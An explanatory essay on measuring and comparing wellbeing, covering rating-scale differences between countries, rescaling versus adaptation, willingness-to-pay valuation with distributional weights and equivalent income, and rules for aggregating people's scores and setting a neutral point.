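Many people also favour the round answers 0, 5 and 10, and this habit is much stronger in some countries than in others. It can exaggerate small differences. Someone who uses only these three numbers will answer 10 instead of 5 if a slightly different question moves their judgement from just below 7.5 to just above it.

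People's habits in using rating scales may start at school. Benjamin and colleagues cite a study by Fernanda Márquez-Padilla and Jorge Álvarez, who found that a country's school pass mark is related to how highly its people rate their lives. Someone who needed 5 out of 10 to pass may see a 5 as "good enough", while someone who needed 7 sees it as failure.

Cultures may also differ in how much satisfaction they think a person should feel. Around 2000, Ed Diener and colleagues asked students in many countries how an ideal person would answer the Satisfaction With Life Scale. Australian students placed the ideal near the top of the scale, while Chinese students placed it around the middle. People who admire moderation may give modest answers however satisfied they are, and a correction for scale use should remove this effect. Or they may care less about being satisfied and more about duty or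 their family's standing. No correction can solve this second problem, because the scores would accurately measure satisfaction, but these people don't see satisfaction as the point of life.

Culture may matter less than this. A 2015 OECD working paper concluded that it plays a limited part in the differences between countries, compared with objective conditions of life. Consistent with this, people in poor, unhealthy countries generally report lower satisfaction. But distortion too small to hide the large gap between rich and poor countries may still change the order of two countries with similar incomes.

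The OECD's updated guidelines (2025) keep life satisfaction as the primary measure and recommend that all national statistics offices ask the same question. The core set also includes questions on whether people find the things they do worthwhile and, for the first time, how much pain they felt in the past week. Researchers have tested the pain scale in many languages, but its top score stands for the worst pain a person can imagine, which differs between people. The OECD accepts that people use scales differently and cites Benjamin and colleagues' method as a way to adjust for this without discarding the data.

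The OECD thinks a decade of research has shown these answers to be meaningful for policy. The evidence supports this better than the stronger claim that national averages are suitable for ranking countries. Barrington-Leigh also thinks it would be premature to change current practice radically, because he found no specific fault in either question that a new question would fix.

### Adaptation or rescaling

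Comparing a country's scores over time avoids differences of language and culture but raises another problem, known as the Easterlin paradox after the economist Richard Easterlin. At any one time, richer people are more satisfied than poorer people, and richer countries are more satisfied than poorer ones, yet in many rich countries average life satisfaction has hardly changed over decades of economic growth.

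Easterlin's explanation is adaptation, in which people get used to a higher standard of living and want more, so they end up no more satisfied than before. The rival explanation is rescaling, a change in what the numbers mean. The top of the Cantril ladder stands for the best possible life, which has improved since the 1950s. A woman who is more satisfied than her grandmother was may still put herself on the same step, because each step now stands for a better life.

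A person's circumstances produce a level of satisfaction, which the person then turns into a number. Adaptation changes how satisfied people are in the same circumstances, and rescaling changes the number they give for the same satisfaction, but surveys record only the number.

Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, try to recover the hidden level of satisfaction from people's memories. Suppose the average answer is 6 in both 1990 and 2000, but people looking back in 2000 rate their lives in 1990 at 5. If they remember correctly, a life they rated 6 by their 1990 standards is only a 5 by their 2000 standards. On the newer scale, their lives have improved by a point, although the official series is flat. Health researchers have long used a similar method to study how patients' ratings change during a serious illness.

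Prati and Senik applied this idea to American surveys from 1959 to 2008, allowing for errors of memory. In the corrected series, Americans became substantially more satisfied between the 1950s and the early 2000s. How closely the rise follows national income and the Human Development Index depends on how they assume the scale changed.

The correction can also reveal a loss. Ukrainians reported about the same average life satisfaction in 2023 as in 2018, despite the Russian invasion, but the corrected scores show a clear negative effect of the war. As an invented example, people might answer 5 in both years but say in 2023 that their lives in 2018 had been a 7. Prati and Senik find something similar for the pandemic in 2020, when reported life satisfaction stayed surprisingly flat in much of the world but the corrected series fell.

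All of these results assume that people remember how satisfied they were. Supporters of adaptation think that people instead recall their past circumstances and infer how satisfied they must have been. An American might remember a small house with no washing machine and conclude that life was worse, even if nobody in the family minded at the time. Such inferences would produce the same low ratings of the past without any rescaling. Prati and Senik accept that nobody has definitively separated the two explanations. They think both may contribute, but they don't estimate how much each does, and they present their series as what satisfaction would look like under rescaling.

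Some of their other evidence supports rescaling. Most people they asked thought that what they meant by 0 or 10 had changed to some extent. This suggests that rescaling happens but doesn't show how much of the flat trend it explains. In several surveys, life events also explained 1.5 to 2 times as much of the variation in the corrected scores as in the ordinary ones. We would expect this if the correction removed distortion, but also if people rebuilt their past satisfaction from the events they remember, since those events would then be part of the corrected score.

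The same doubt applies to the effect of having a child, which turns positive after the correction. Parents may have become both more satisfied and stricter in their scoring, or they may find it hard to imagine that they were ever content without their children.

Pure adaptation is hard to believe in Ukraine's case, because it would mean that Ukrainians were as satisfied in the middle of an invasion as in 2018. The American case is less clear, since people could easily get used to a washing machine. If Americans adapted, decades of growth added little to their satisfaction, but if they rescaled, growth may have added a great deal. A government that aimed to raise the official average would then have missed that gain.

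### Rescaling in a trial

A programme can change how its own participants use the scale. *Scale norming undermines the use of life satisfaction for charity evaluation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives an invented example in which a charity's participants report a rise from 5 to 5.5. Looking back, they rate their old life at 3. On their new scale they have gained 2.5 points, five times as much as the charity recorded.

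Comparison with a control group cancels out any rescaling that happens to everyone, such as from a change in what people see on television. But if the programme itself changes people's standards, only the treated group's scores change meaning. Benjamin and colleagues therefore warn that randomisation makes it safe to ignore scale use only if the treatment doesn't affect it. Therapy is an obvious concern because it encourages people to think differently about their lives. A woman who learns to expect more may understate her progress, or she may learn to judge herself less harshly and give a higher score for much the same life.

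Asking participants at the end to rate their earlier lives would give researchers a warning sign with little extra effort. It wouldn't reveal the true effect, because people who have finished a course of therapy may want to believe it worked and remember their earlier lives as worse than they were.

### Whether the differences are small enough to ignore

*A Happy Probability About Happiness (and Other) Scales* (Plant, 2024) defends treating scores as comparable. Plant, a philosopher who founded the Happier Lives Institute, compares each person's scale to a measuring stick. Random differences between sticks cancel out in a large sample, but comparisons would be biased if, for example, everyone in Finland had a stick that differed in the same way from those used elsewhere.

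Plant also gives a reason to expect people to use the scale in similar ways. People who answer a survey usually want the researcher to understand them. Nobody has told them exactly what a 7 means, so their best option is to use the scale as they expect others to. The natural choice is to space the numbers evenly and have the ends represent the best and worst that people can realistically experience. If most people reason this way, their answers will be comparable even though they never discussed it.

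After reviewing the evidence, Plant concludes that large departures from comparability are unlikely and that small ones would overturn few findings. He thinks that, at worst, researchers might have to conclude that women are happier than men rather than the reverse, and change the international rankings slightly. He adds that anyone who rejects comparability must hold some other view of how people answer, which researchers could use to correct the scores.

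Benjamin and colleagues' results partly support Plant, since their correction hardly changed what predicts life satisfaction. His claim about rankings looks weaker after Barrington-Leigh's comparison, published the following year, because Egypt moves from near the top to near the bottom, which is more than a slight change. Plant could reply that nobody has shown scale use to be the cause. That would defend the theory, but it wouldn't help an official decide which of Egypt's two scores to believe.

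His argument is also strongest for people who share a language and have seen the same kinds of ratings all their lives. An Egyptian farmer has little reason to know how people in Japan use a scale, and may never have rated anything from 0 to 10 before. The argument also gives a reason to expect rescaling over time. If a 10 stands for the best life anyone can realistically have, it stands for a better life in 2026 than it did in 1959. Neighbours could agree on what the numbers meant in each of those years, even though the meaning had changed between them.

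## Preference satisfaction: choices, prices and informed wants

Economists worried about comparing one person's satisfaction with another's long before researchers asked people to rate their lives on a ladder scale. In the 1930s, many stopped trying to measure feelings and used choices and willingness to pay instead.

### Robbins's objection

English economists of the time often defended redistribution by arguing that a pound matters less to a rich man than to a poor one, because the more you have of something, the less you value a little more of it. Moving money from rich to poor would therefore raise total satisfaction, provided production didn't fall.

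Robbins (1932) agreed that each person values extra goods less and less, but denied that this lets us compare the satisfaction of different people. If two economists disagree about whether a baker prefers tea or coffee at today's prices, they can ask him or watch him shop. But if they disagree about whether the baker gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than his landlord gets from £2,000, each man may claim to get more, and no observation would show who is right. Robbins wrote that a blood test "would be a test of blood, not satisfaction". Nobody could disprove a man's claim that his caste gets ten times as much satisfaction as a lower caste from the same income.

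Robbins didn't want governments to act on such claims. He thought it convenient to assume that people have equal capacity for satisfaction, and believed that societies that assumed otherwise were unstable. He objected only to calling the assumption science. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, a 1938 comment, he called the practical implications of the dispute very slender.

Scarantino's *On the Role of Values in Economic Science* describes the New Welfare Economics, a movement that tried to judge policies without comparing one person's wellbeing with another's. Its basic test was the Pareto criterion, under which a change is an improvement if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Almost every real policy makes somebody worse off, so the criterion rarely settles whether to adopt one. In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a weaker test, which a policy passes if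 the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. To apply it, officials have to express gains and losses in money.

### From choices to prices

*Valuation of the impact of roadworks and flooding* (Fujiwara, Houston and colleagues, 2018), a report for the water company Anglian Water, explains the two usual ways of finding a price for something that shops don't sell.

Revealed preference methods infer what people value from what they do. Researchers can add up what households spend on flood defences, or compare house prices. If two houses are alike except that one is on a street that floods, and it sells for £5,000 less, buyers seem to value avoiding the floods at £5,000. Such pairs are hard to find, because the street that floods may also be noisier. Buyers also may not know that the street floods.

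Stated preference methods use surveys. In contingent valuation, researchers ask people the most they would pay. In choice modelling, they show people several packages of services, each with a cost, and use their choices to work out how much they would pay for each service. If adding £1 to the annual bill lowers a package's appeal by 0.02 and halving the risk of a flood raises it by 0.3, then halving the risk is worth 0.3 ÷ 0.02 = £15 a year.

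Surveys can cover plans that don't exist yet and benefits that don't show up in market data. But respondents don't have to pay, and they may exaggerate to influence a decision. They also struggle with small risks. Suppose people say they would pay £20 to cut the yearly chance of a flood from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000, and also £20 to cut it from 20 in 10,000 to 10 in 10,000. The first answer implies a value of £200,000 for each flood avoided, and the second implies £20,000.

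Ofwat (2023), the water regulator for England and Wales, published a study in which customers made choices that showed how badly different service problems would affect them. The study avoided small changes in risk because earlier respondents had been too insensitive to them. The results put an unexpected 24-hour water cut at £204 and a two-month emergency drought restriction at £236. Hess (2023), who reviewed the study, considered it very robust but thought the difference between the two values surprisingly small. People may have trouble valuing events they have never experienced, however carefully researchers word the question.

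### Why the rich count for more

Willingness to pay depends on how much people want something and on how much money they have. Economists often assume that wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, as HM Treasury did when it calculated the value of a WELLBY. Suppose a flood barrier adds a small amount *b* to a household's wellbeing. The most the household would pay, *p*, is the sum that leaves it no better or worse off than before:

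ln(income − *p*) + *b* = ln(income), so *p* = income × (1 − e⁻ᵇ)

With *b* = 0.01, every household would pay about 1% of its income. A household on £80,000 would pay £796 and one on £10,000 would pay £99.50, although the barrier benefits both equally.

A hundred such rich households on one street would pay £79,600 in total for a barrier, and a hundred such poor households on another would pay £9,950. If the barrier costs £50,000, it passes a cost-benefit test on the rich street and fails on the poor one.

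The Kaldor-Hicks test can even favour taking the barrier away from the poor. If it already stood on their street, they would need about £10,050 in total to accept losing it. The rich could pay that and still gain almost £70,000. But the test doesn't require them to pay, so the poor households could lose their barrier and get nothing.

Economists who defend unweighted willingness to pay reply that governments should choose the projects with the largest money value and help the poor through taxes and benefits instead. That works if the government does both. An official who controls only the flood budget can't assume that someone else will compensate the poor street.

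The answer also depends on whether the survey asks what people would pay to avoid a loss or what they would accept in compensation for it. The first sum can't exceed what they have, while the second has no limit. On the same formula, someone with £30,000 a year would pay at most about £19,000 to avoid a loss of *b* = 1, but would need about £51,500 to accept it.

### Weights and equivalent income

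Distributional weights are the simplest correction. Officials multiply each person's willingness to pay by a weight that falls as income rises:

total benefit = Σ (reference income ÷ incomeᵢ)^η × *p*ᵢ

Here *i* stands for each person, and η (eta) sets how quickly an extra pound loses value as income grows. If η is 0, everyone's pounds count equally. If η is 1, which corresponds to the logarithm, the weights exactly cancel the income effect in the flood example. The 2022 edition of the UK's Green Book used 1.3. With a reference income of £30,000, the results are:

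| | Household on £10,000 | Household on £80,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to pay | £99.50 | £796 |
| Weighted with η = 1 | £298.50 | £298.50 |
| Weighted with η = 1.3 | £415 | £222 |

Without weights, the city would favour the rich street. It would be indifferent if η is 1 and favour the poor street if η is 1.3. Whoever chooses η therefore decides how much more a pound matters to one person than to another, which is the judgement Robbins said science couldn't supply. A city that leaves out the weights still makes this judgement, because it is in effect setting η to 0.

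The economist Marc Fleurbaey has developed a different answer, called equivalent income. It starts by fixing a reference level for everything other than income, such as full health. A person's equivalent income is the income that, together with the reference level, they would find exactly as good as their actual situation:

equivalent income = actual income − willingness to pay to reach the reference level

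Farid earns £30,000 a year and has a chronic illness. He would give up £12,000 a year to be healthy, so his equivalent income is £18,000. Eva is healthy and earns £20,000, which is also her equivalent income, so Farid counts as worse off. The calculation uses each person's own view of how much health matters and does not require measuring how satisfied they feel.

But the result can depend on the reference level. Suppose we use Farid's illness as the reference instead, and that Eva would need only £4,000 more a year to put up with it.

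| | Actual situation | Reference: full health | Reference: Farid's illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eva | Healthy, £20,000 | £20,000 | £24,000 |
| Farid | Ill, £30,000 | £18,000 | £30,000 |

Now Eva counts as worse off, though neither person's situation or preferences have changed. The ranking can flip because the two disagree about how bad the illness is. If they had the same preferences, both references would rank them the same way. Full health is a natural reference for health, but it is much less clear what the reference should be for family life or religion.

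Equivalent income also needs a rule for combining different people's figures. Under the logarithmic formula, the same improvement in health raises a rich person's equivalent income by more pounds than a poor person's, so simply adding the pounds would bring back the original problem.

John Harsanyi proposed another way of comparing people's wellbeing in 1953. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (Greaves and Lederman, 2016) describes the idea as preferences over situations that include people's own preferences. You ask whether you would rather be Eva, with Eva's wants, or Farid, with Farid's. But people may answer differently, and then someone has to decide whose answer counts.

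### Wants that don't make a life go better

Even a perfect way of comparing preferences would be a poor measure of wellbeing if getting what you want doesn't always benefit you. Some wants are based on mistakes. For example, a man with a peanut allergy might order a curry without knowing that it contains peanuts. He gets the meal he wanted, but eating it puts him in hospital.

Other wants concern things outside the person's own life, like Parfit's wish that a stranger would recover. In a stated preference survey, a woman might offer £10 a year to protect a wetland she will never visit. HM Treasury calls this kind of value non-use value, and notes that such surveys can capture it but that it is hard to capture with life satisfaction questions. Non-use value is a good reason to protect the wetland, but doing so does not clearly benefit her.

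People also want things for others. If a mother would pay £500 for her son's treatment and he would pay £500 himself, adding the two may count his recovery twice. Leaving out her £500 seems wrong too, because his illness also makes her life worse. Fanciullo argues in *On Sense and Preference* that economists have overlooked a distinction between two senses of "preference", only one of which is closely connected to welfare. The mother may prefer to give up her holiday for her son in the sense that she chooses to, even if that isn't best for her.

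The standard reply is to count only informed preferences about one's own life. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, separates three versions of the theory:

- actual preferences, which are whatever people happen to want
- informed preferences, which people can form with accurate information and careful judgement
- ideal preferences, which they would have with complete information and unlimited powers of reasoning

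Fumagalli defends the middle version, informed preferences. Actual preferences include the order for the curry, and nobody knows what a person with unlimited powers of reasoning would want. Informed preferences need only be accurate and consistent enough for the choice in question, so choosing lunch requires less information than choosing an operation.

The problem with this reply is that someone must decide what counts as informed. If a smoker has read the warning on the packet, does she also need to know the statistics, or to have spent a day on a cancer ward? The economists Ben McQuillin and Robert Sugden call the idea of complete information "inescapably normative", meaning that nobody can define it without a view about what matters.

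More information doesn't rule out strange aims either. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wellbeing welfare utility and quality of life* uses John Rawls's example of a man whose aim in life is to count the blades of grass in various lawns. He accepts that the results are useless and interest nobody, and his reasoning is logically sound. An informed preference theory implies that counting grass is good for him unless we add a rule against pointless aims. That rule would come from an objective list.

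Relying on consistent choices can limit the official's discretion. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel treat one option as clearly better for a person only if that person never chooses the other when both are available. If you pick whichever of fruit and cake is at eye level, the method can't rank them for you, unless one choice was plainly a mistake. This is suitably cautious, but the method will often give no answer, and someone still has to decide that shelf height is irrelevant.

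Informed preferences also lack the advantage that Robbins saw in studying choices. Economists can find out what the baker wants by watching him, but they can't observe what he would want if he knew more. They can give him the information and see whether he changes his mind, but an official who dislikes his choice can always say that he still doesn't know enough.

### Whether people choose what would satisfy them

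If people always chose what they expected to make them most satisfied, preferences and life satisfaction would differ only when people predicted wrongly. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, tested whether people choose this way with 2,699 Americans: 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, 1,000 adults in a national telephone survey and 633 students at Cornell University. The study used 13 imaginary choices, though no group saw all of them. One choice was between a job that paid $80,000 and allowed 7.5 hours of sleep a night and a job that paid $140,000 but had unusual hours and allowed only six.

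Most participants said both which option they would choose and which would make them happier or more satisfied. The two answers matched 83% of the time on average. In Denver, people's answers about life satisfaction differed from their choices in 11% of cases, compared with 17% for their answers to two questions about happiness.

The mismatches were systematic. In all seven scenarios that set money against something else, people favoured money more in their choices than in their predictions of what would make them better off. In the choice between jobs, 12% of the Denver patients expected to be better off with more sleep but chose the money, and only 1% did the reverse. Among the students the figures were 23% and 1%. When students chose between an apple and an orange, a test case in which little else was at stake, their choices and predictions differed in only 5% of answers.

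The students' answers also suggest what people care about besides happiness. Expected happiness was by far the best single predictor of choice, but a sense of purpose, control over one's life, the family's happiness and social status also helped predict it. Choice and expected happiness differed most on an important decision, whether to choose a practical career or follow one's interests. Of the students who expected one option to make them happier, 35% would choose the practical career even though they expected to be happier following their interests, and 3% would follow their interests even though they expected to be happier in the practical career.

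These choices were imaginary, and people may behave differently when real money is at stake. Asking the same person both questions may also have exaggerated the differences, since the average gap fell from 10.8 percentage points to 7.4 when separate groups answered them. But only 7% of the students said that any mismatch in their answers was a mistake. Most seem to have meant both answers, which is evidence against treating life satisfaction as the only thing people want.

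The result also affects prices based on life satisfaction, since these depend on how much income raises satisfaction. Suppose an illness lowers life satisfaction by 0.5 points and an extra £1,000 raises it by 0.05, so £10,000 would offset the illness. If people choose as if £1,000 added 0.08 points, the price falls to £6,250. Life satisfaction may therefore give higher prices than willingness to pay, even when people predict their own satisfaction perfectly. Miles Kimball, one of the researchers, concludes in *National Well-Being Indexes and Goodhart's Law* (2019) that traditional economic indicators probably give income too much weight and single questions about satisfaction give it too little.

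### Two prices for a flooded home

Anglian Water had to decide how much to spend on keeping sewage out of its customers' homes. It obtained one price from a stated preference survey and another from life satisfaction data. HM Treasury recalculated the life satisfaction prices with its £13,000 WELLBY and compared the two sets:

| Price per affected property | Life satisfaction | Stated preference |
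|---|---|---|
| Sewage inside the home | £145,220 | £101,500 |
| Clean water inside the home | £42,172 | £32,869 |
| Sewage outside the home | £16,375 | £7,200 |

A scheme that cost £120,000 for each home it saved from sewage would pass by life satisfaction and fail by stated preference.

To obtain the life satisfaction prices, Fujiwara and colleagues matched the company's flood records with the answers of 64,526 people in a national survey. People who lived within 50 metres of an indoor sewage flood in the previous six months rated their lives 0.508 points lower than similar people elsewhere. They had experienced an average of 1.10 floods, so each flood lowered life satisfaction by 0.46 points per person, or 1.10 points for an average household of 2.39 people. Over six months, that loss is 0.55 WELLBYs, worth about £7,200. Multiplying by the 32 households within 50 metres and dividing by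 the 1.58 properties that a flood typically enters gives about £145,000 per flooded property.

Several differences between the methods could explain the gap. The life satisfaction data come from people who lived near real floods, whereas survey respondents had to imagine one. The survey also asked about small reductions in risk, which people find hard to value. The life satisfaction price includes neighbours' distress and assigns it to the flooded property. It leaves out pure concern for strangers, which may have raised the stated preference figure. People also give money extra weight in their choices, which would widen the gap in the direction observed.

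The gap could also be due to chance. Only 85 people in the sample lived within 50 metres of a recent indoor sewage flood. Fujiwara and colleagues used a different conversion into money and estimated £166,549 per property, and their 90% confidence interval works out at roughly £49,000 to £280,000. The stated preference figure lies well inside that interval.

Another reason to doubt the higher price is that, if only the households with sewage indoors had suffered, each person in them would have had to lose more than nine points out of ten for six months. Few people start high enough to fall that far, so either the neighbours also suffered a good deal or something else about those streets explains part of the difference.

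The two methods agree much better on which floods are worst. Both rank sewage indoors as the worst, followed by clean water indoors and then sewage outdoors. But they seem to disagree about repeated flooding. In the life satisfaction data, a second flood did less harm than the first, perhaps because people had adapted. In an earlier stated preference survey for the company, the customers who had been flooded most often were willing to pay the most to prevent flooding. Those customers would be near the top of the company's priorities if it used willingness to pay, but might be lower if it used life satisfaction.

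### Households, villages and unfamiliar questions

People almost everywhere buy and sell, so a price in pounds may be easier to use across cultures than a score out of ten. But few people have put a price on clean air, and a farmer who grows most of the family's food may have little cash to offer. Researchers sometimes ask how many days of work or bags of rice people would give instead. This makes the question more familiar, though a day of work is also harder for some people to give up than for others.

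The value implied by people's choices can differ greatly from the value they state. In rural Kenya, Michael Kremer and colleagues studied how far households would walk to springs that had been protected from contamination. In 2011 they reported that the value of cleaner water implied by these walks was much lower than both the value people stated in surveys and the values health planners use. The families may have been too poor to give up the time, or may not have known how much clean water protects children, but neither explanation means that a child's health matters less in Kenya.

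It is also unclear whose preferences a household's choices reveal. In the late 1970s, the British government replaced a tax allowance for children, which mostly raised fathers' pay, with a cash benefit for mothers. Shelly Lundberg, Robert Pollak and Terence Wales found in 1997 that, after the change, families spent more on women's and children's clothes relative to men's. If each family had a single set of preferences, it shouldn't have mattered which parent received the money. A survey of only household heads may therefore record the husband's wants as the whole family's.

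In some societies, the individual may be the wrong unit of analysis. A village may hold a sacred forest in trust for ancestors and descendants, so that no living person has the right to name a price for it. A refusal to answer a survey about its value is important information. But researchers often classify such refusals as protests and remove them from the average, so the people who object most to selling the forest have no effect on its price.

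Asking the village to decide together would respect its rules, but the elders might speak for women or younger people who disagree. Willingness to pay is most credible across cultures for ordinary goods that people buy for themselves, and least credible for shared or sacred things and for benefits to people who don't control the family's money.

### What happens when you maximise willingness to pay

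An official or computer program that maximised total willingness to pay would mostly serve people with money. This already happens in markets. In the 1990s the manufacturer of eflornithine, a treatment for sleeping sickness, stopped making it because the African patients who needed it couldn't pay enough. In 2000 a cream containing the same drug went on sale in the United States to reduce women's facial hair. The patients' lives depended on the drug, but their willingness to pay was low because they were poor.

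Distributional weights would correct much of this bias, but not a second one, which comes from people's low expectations. Suppose a charity with £3,000 tries to satisfy as many wants as it can among equally poor women. One wants to train as a nurse, which costs £3,000, and 300 others each want a cooking pot that costs £10. The charity will buy the pots, which may be right, since 300 families benefit. But if some of the women want only a pot because they have never had reason to hope for more, their low expectations raise the charity's score.

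The same charity would avoid people whose needs are expensive to meet, such as a disabled man who wants a home he can move around in. Weighting wants by their strength would help him, but the amount he would pay is a poor measure of strength if he has no money, and asking him to rate his want out of ten would bring back the problem of comparing wants between people. An optimiser that can influence what people want could spend even less by encouraging wants that cost almost nothing to satisfy.

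## Adding up people: totals, priority and the neutral point

Two officials can agree on everything a programme does and still disagree about whether to fund it, because each kind of measure counts different things. Suppose a health authority can afford counselling for 1,000 people or surgery for 100 people, but not both. These figures are invented:

| Measure | Counselling for 1,000 people | Surgery for 100 people |
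|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | 500 WELLBYs | 70 WELLBYs |
| Health | 30 QALYs | 40 QALYs |
| Capabilities | 30 capability-years | 25 capability-years |
| Willingness to pay | £400,000 | £600,000 |

A capability-year here is a year at full capability on a scale from 0 to 1, like the ICECAP-A's.

Counselling scores higher on life satisfaction and capabilities, while surgery scores higher on health and willingness to pay. All eight figures could be accurate. The EQ-5D has only one question about anxiety or depression, so counselling that adds half a point to a patient's life satisfaction may add only 0.03 QALYs. Surgery patients would each pay £6,000 and counselling patients £400, but the surgery patients may have more money.

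The authority can't add the four rows because they are in different units. Converting QALYs into WELLBYs doesn't solve the problem, because at HM Treasury's rate of seven WELLBYs per QALY, counselling is worth 210 WELLBYs and surgery 280, whereas the patients' life satisfaction scores give 500 and 70. The authority has to decide which measure comes closest to what it wants to achieve.

### Rules for combining scores

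A measure alone doesn't settle who should benefit. Suppose Mira, Jon and Lea score 3, 6 and 8 out of 10. Option X would raise Lea's score by 1.5, and option Y would raise Mira's by 1. Which option is better depends on the aggregation rule, the formula that turns many people's scores into one total or ranking.

| Rule | Formula | Option X (3, 6, 9.5) | Option Y (4, 6, 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | *w*₁ + … + *w*ₙ | **18.5** | 18 |
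| Average | (*w*₁ + … + *w*ₙ) ÷ *n* | **6.17** | 6 |
| Prioritarian, with square roots | √*w*₁ + … + √*w*ₙ | 7.26 | **7.28** |
| Geometric mean | (*w*₁ × … × *w*ₙ)^(1/*n*) | 5.55 | **5.77** |
| Maximin | the lowest of *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ | 3 | **4** |

X has the higher total and average because Lea would gain more than Mira. Y ranks higher under the other three rules because Mira is worse off.

Prioritarian rules give extra weight to gains for people who are worse off. They add up *g*(*w*₁) + … + *g*(*w*ₙ), where *g* is a function that rises more and more slowly. If *g* is the square root, Mira's gain counts as 0.268 and Lea's as 0.254. The geometric mean, which UNDP uses to combine the three parts of the Human Development Index, ranks options in the same order as a sum of logarithms, so it is prioritarian too.

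Someone has to choose *g*. If we raise each score to the power of 0.6 instead of 0.5 (the square root), Lea's gain counts as 0.378 and Mira's as 0.364, so X wins. Choosing the power is a moral judgement, like choosing distributional weights on income, and no wellbeing survey can show which power is right.

The choice of rule doesn't always change the decision. Suppose the counselling patients start at 6 and gain 0.5 points each for a year, while the surgery patients start at 2 and gain 0.7. With square roots, counselling still produces the larger total gain, about 100 compared with 23. Of the rules in the table, only maximin could favour surgery.

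### What each rule needs from the scale

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that if we know only how each person ranks three or more options, no rule for combining those rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions, including that no single person dictates the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains that comparing people's wellbeing can avoid this result, and that different rules need different kinds of comparison.

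Adding up wellbeing requires that people's gains be comparable. It is therefore a problem if Lea uses more of the scale than Mira to report the same changes in wellbeing, but not if Lea always answers a point too high. Averaging has the same requirements as long as the same people exist under every option.

Maximin requires only that we can tell who is worst off. The steps on the scale can be any length, provided everyone uses the same scale. But if Mira looks worst off only because she gives low ratings, the help goes to the wrong person.

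Prioritarian rules that use square roots or other powers need comparable gains, comparable levels and a meaningful zero. Suppose a survey company numbers the same eleven answers from 1 to 11 instead of from 0 to 10. Mira's gain now counts as √5 − √4 = 0.236 and Lea's as √10.5 − √9 = 0.240, so the square-root rule now favours X even though nobody's life has changed.

If zero stands for a life that is neither good nor bad, people with bad lives have negative scores, which have no real square root. *Utils and Shmutils* (Nebel, 2021) shows that setting zero at the worst score in any available option doesn't work either. Ann and Bob are equally miserable, and we can raise both by 1 point or Bob alone by 3. The square roots add up to 2 if we help both and 1.73 if we help only Bob. Then someone proposes a third option that would make both 100 points worse off. Zero moves down by 100, the sums become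 20.10 and 20.15, and helping only Bob now has the higher total. An adviser who favours Bob could therefore change the decision by adding an option that nobody would choose.

Nebel rejects this family of rules. Other prioritarian formulas, such as adding up −e^(−*w*), work with negative scores and don't depend on where zero is. But their results change if the scale runs to 100 instead of 10, unless someone adjusts the formula to match.

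### Whether the worse off should come first

The usual complaint about totals is that they ignore who gains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) illustrates this with a case from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, with numbers added by Parfit. A family can move to a suburb, which would suit their healthy child, or to a city, where their other child could get treatment for a serious illness. The children's wellbeing would be 25 and 9 in the suburb, and 20 and 10 in the city. The suburb has the higher total, by 34 to 30, but moving there helps the child who is already much better off.

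The suburb still scores higher, 8 to 7.63, when we add square roots. A parent who thinks the family should move to the city must give the sick child even more priority than square roots give.

Defenders of totals reply that maximising total wellbeing already tends to favour the poor, since a pound usually does more for them. Harsanyi offered another defence. If you had an equal chance of being each person in a society, your expected wellbeing would be the average, so your best choice would be the option with the highest average. For a fixed group of people, that option also has the highest total. The argument works only if a chance of gaining one point always makes up for an equal chance of losing one. Someone who might turn out to be Mira could reasonably be more cautious. Other critics doubt that fairness has anything to do with what a self-interested gambler would choose.

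Prioritarian rules can also give strange advice when only one person is involved. Suppose Anandi has an equal chance of developing a severe or a slight impairment, and needs treatment before anyone knows which.

| | If severe | If slight | Average wellbeing | Average square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 4 | 7 | 5.5 | **2.32** |
| Treatment B | 2 | 10 | **6** | 2.29 |

Treatment B is the better bet for Anandi, and her treatment affects nobody else. Yet an official who takes the square root of each possible result would choose A. The philosophers Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve, who devised the case, think the official is applying a principle to one person that makes sense only when weighing the interests of different people.

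Some prioritarians accept the point and give priority to the worse off only when people's interests conflict. Others take the square root of each person's expected wellbeing, which makes B the right choice for Anandi but creates a problem when more than one person is involved. Suppose a coin toss will leave either Carlie at 80 and Dave at 20, or the reverse. Each has an expected wellbeing of 50, so this method ranks the toss equal to giving both of them 50 for certain, even though the toss is sure to leave one of them badly off. Any rule that favours moving wellbeing from the better off to the worse off faces a version of this dilemma. Totals avoid it, but only because they are indifferent to such transfers, so I find it hard to regard this as a decisive advantage.

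Caring about the worse off is different from caring about equality itself. Someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself must accept that making Jon and Lea as badly off as Mira would be an improvement in one respect, although nobody gains. Parfit called this the levelling down objection. Prioritarians avoid it because they give Mira priority for her low score, however well anyone else is doing.

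Maximin takes priority to its limit, so the smallest gain for the worst-off person outweighs any loss to people who would still be better off than her. If the authority could either raise Mira from 3 to 3.01 or raise Jon and Lea by a point each, it would have to help Mira. John Rawls, the philosopher best known for this kind of rule, applied it to basic goods such as income rather than to wellbeing. His version is less extreme, because £100 always raises a person's income by £100, while some people's wellbeing is very hard to improve. But it ignores Sen's point that people need different amounts of money to live equally well.

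### What an extra year of life is worth

To compare saving lives with improving them, the authority also needs a neutral point, the score at which a further year of life counts as neither good nor bad for the person. Leaving aside grief and any discount for uncertainty about the future, the formula is:

WELLBYs gained = extra years × (score − neutral point)

| Neutral point | Ten more years at a score of 4 | Ten years at 5 instead of 4 |
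|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 10 |
| 5 | −10 | 10 |

Where the neutral point is set doesn't affect the value of improving a life, but it can determine whether saving a life counts as a large benefit or a harm.

Both ends of this range have implications that are hard to accept. If the neutral point is 0, no life can be bad for the person living it, even one of constant agony. If it is 5, extending the life of an average person in Rwanda would count as harm, because average life satisfaction there is around 3. Yet *The elephant in the bednet* (Plant, McGuire and Dupret, 2022) notes that 90% of Rwandans say they are happy or very happy.

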